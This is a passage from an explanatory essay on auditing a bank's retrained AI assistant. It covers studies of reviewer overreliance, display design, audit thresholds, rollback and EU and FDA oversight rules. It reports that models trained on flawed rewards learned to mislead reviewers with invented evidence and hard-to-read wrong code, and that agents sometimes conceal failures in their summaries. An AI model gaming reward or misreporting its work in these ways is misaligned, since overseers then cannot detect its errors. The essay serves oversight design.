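The researchers trained the reading model with two scorers, one that had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and another that had learned from general preferences between chatbots' answers. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest available tests, which imitated the reviewers' habit of trying a few easy cases. The table shows how often reviewers accepted wrong answers, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

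| Task and scorer | Time limit | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific scorer | 3 minutes | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general scorer | 3 minutes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 10 minutes | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. Reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not trying less hard. But those programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the reviewer wrote. In the reading task, the trained models invented more convincing evidence. Models that Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness misled people far less when their answers were wrong, so the flawed reward seems to be the cause, not reinforcement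 learning as such.

Nobody can read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes, so acceptance rates would probably be lower if reviewers had more time. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limits or test reviewers of different ability. But the limits were the same before and after training, so they cannot by themselves explain the increase.

This means the share of faults the bank's reviewers miss can change with every update. Suppose 5% of the assistant's replies are wrong both before and after an update, but reviewers accept 41.0% of the wrong ones before it and 65.1% after it. The recorded fault rate would fall by about 40%, from 2.95% to 1.75%, even though the assistant was wrong just as often. Planted cases should therefore include mistakes by the current version, which someone has to find first by checking a few of its replies slowly and thoroughly.

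Reviewers' confidence cannot replace such a check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced a fault. The researchers had told participants that passing the automatic checks did not guarantee correct code. In 71 tasks, the faulty code passed these checks, and participants fixed the fault in 28 of them. In 79% of the other 43 tasks, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

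The time participants spent was more informative. They spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not, though part of the difference must be the time the repair took. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the hidden faults and advanced programmers fixed 57.1%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

Experts can do badly even on work that resembles the bank's. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians edited AI-written replies to 18 patients' messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of them and overlooked missing information about as often as false statements.

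### Helping reviewers without steering them

An AI system could gather evidence for the reviewer, but it can also mislead her. Jain and colleagues tested several kinds of help on the 280 sentences about which their AI rater was least confident. Individual reviewers judged 69.3% of the sentences correctly without help, and 73.3% when they could see the rater's search results and selected quotations but not its verdict. This evidence improved their accuracy when the rater was right (from 71.3% to 79.3%) and did not reduce it when the rater was wrong (61.5% without the evidence, 64.0% with it).

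Adding the rater's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86% when the rater was right, but when it was wrong, reviewers did significantly worse than without help. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Combining the rater's confident verdicts with the majority votes of reviewers who saw only the evidence gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when reviewers had no help.

In a later round with more practised reviewers, the evidence no longer had a detectable benefit, and showing them everything, including the verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. The bank would need to repeat such a test from time to time to check that its display still helps reviewers.

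Talking to the model does not reliably solve the problem either. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people answered difficult questions in medicine, law and an artificial language. They were right 55% of the time before consulting GPT-3.5 and 71% afterwards, but they would have reached 75% by accepting all the model's answers. Participants who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers were more accurate when the model was wrong, but not detectably more accurate overall. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and the researchers had not planned the analysis that found the benefit when the model was wrong.

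A clearer display can create false confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed an interface that showed a task's requirements and an AI agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

When reviewers see the AI's output seems to matter more. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, compared two ways of showing a computer's marks on mammograms. Participants who searched the image themselves before seeing the marks missed fewer cancers than those who saw both together, and they raised no more false alarms. When participants could choose whether to see the marks, few chose to see them. *DOCUEVAL* (2025), a tool for evaluating documents, enforces the same order by showing reviewers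 the AI's evaluation only after they finish their own.

The bank could do the same. The reviewer would read the real exchange and the courier's record, save her score, and only then see the scorer's. If the two differ, she can look again and correct any mistake. The software should keep both her original and corrected scores, and use the original to measure how far the scorer differs from reviewers, because the corrected score is no longer independent of the scorer's.

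### What the operator has to provide

A reviewer can judge only what the operator shows her. The bank should draw its sample from the complete log of exchanges, using software that the assistant can neither read nor influence. Reviewers also need the messages and tool results instead of the assistant's summary. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends comparing agents' summaries with the raw records of what they did, since agents sometimes conceal failures.

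Tired reviewers can damage the training as well as the audit. If they start approving fluent replies without checking them, and those approvals go into the training data, the assistant learns to write replies that are easy to approve. Mitchell and colleagues suggest breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI help. They also suggest watching for signs such as shorter reviews with an unchanged approval rate, but warn that this is workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse and staff could learn to game.

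For each version of the assistant, the bank needs a record of the earlier version it started from, its training data, the user predictor, the scorer with its instructions, and the audit results. If reviewers discovered in June that a scorer introduced in March overrates warm promises, they could use these records to find which versions were trained with that scorer and which user predictors learned from conversations with those versions. The bank could then go back to February's version, if it had kept a copy. Wolf and colleagues' experiments suggest that correcting the scorer and continuing from June's version might not be enough.

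The bank should set the trigger for such a step before it sees the results, while nobody has a release to defend. Suppose it will tolerate false promises in at most 1% of replies. At that rate, a weekly sample of 2,000 would contain 20 on average, and reviewers who miss 30% of them would find 14. The count will vary by chance, so 23 or more would be strong evidence that the true rate is above the limit, and 6 or fewer would be strong evidence that it is below. A count from 7 to 22 would be inconclusive on its own, so the rule must also say what happens then. For example, the bank could pause further training and double the sample.

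Somebody on duty must then have the authority to stop the training and restore an earlier version without asking permission from people whose targets depend on the new one. Mitchell and colleagues similarly argue that reviewers should not be people who benefit when a reply passes. The bank should also rehearse the procedure. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o, and at the bank's volume a delay that long would mean more than 140,000 further exchanges. Restoring the assistant doesn't help customers who are still waiting for a card, so the bank must also find the affected conversations and contact those customers.

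### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight, turns some of these duties into law, but only for "high-risk" AI systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that these are either products or safety components covered by existing EU product law, or systems for uses listed in the Act, such as education and the administration of justice. Most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act, but they are not necessarily high-risk. An assistant that only tracks missing cards probably is not, whereas one that assessed customers' creditworthiness generally would be.

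The European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers (the companies that develop these systems or put their name on them) to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it for unexpected behaviour, interpret its output correctly, override that output, and stop the system safely. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk. For most systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it.

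Article 14 sets no audit rate, no limit on the share of faults that reviewers may miss and no duty to keep an earlier version ready. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that effective oversight remains difficult to define. Article 14 does require that overseers be able to "remain aware" of their tendency to rely too much on the system. Awareness may not be enough. Jain and colleagues warned their reviewers that the AI's verdicts could be wrong, and many still followed those verdicts. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems designed to run largely without people.

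Article 15(4) comes closest to addressing self-training loops. In the text from *AI Act Documents*, it covers high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations, which the article calls feedback loops. They must also take measures against any loops that remain. If the bank's assistant were high-risk and trained on conversations shaped by its own false promises, that would be such a loop. It is less clear whether the rule covers a system that doesn't change while in use but whose developer trains a replacement every week. The article also doesn't set a test for how much reduction is enough.

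Neither article applies to these systems yet. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a recent amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems with the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for those that form part of regulated products.

### Change control plans for medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure for medical devices whose software will change after approval. Normally, a manufacturer needs a new authorisation for a significant change. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan when it applies to market the device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

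In December 2024 guidance for AI-enabled devices, the FDA recommends that a manufacturer's plan for changing a device include a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol should explain how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, decide whether the new version is good enough, and release it. A company that makes software for finding tumours could, for example, commit to releasing a retrained version only if it reaches a stated accuracy on a separate set of scans.

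The FDA's plans come closer than the EU articles to fixing thresholds in advance, because the regulator sees the tests and the pass mark before the change happens. But the plans are optional and cover only medical devices, so they don't apply to a bank's assistant, for example. The guidance sets no general pass mark or audit rate, which leaves much to the FDA's judgement of each plan. The tests also depend on accurate reference answers. If the radiologists who label the scans miss some tumours, a retrained device can pass every test while missing the same ones.
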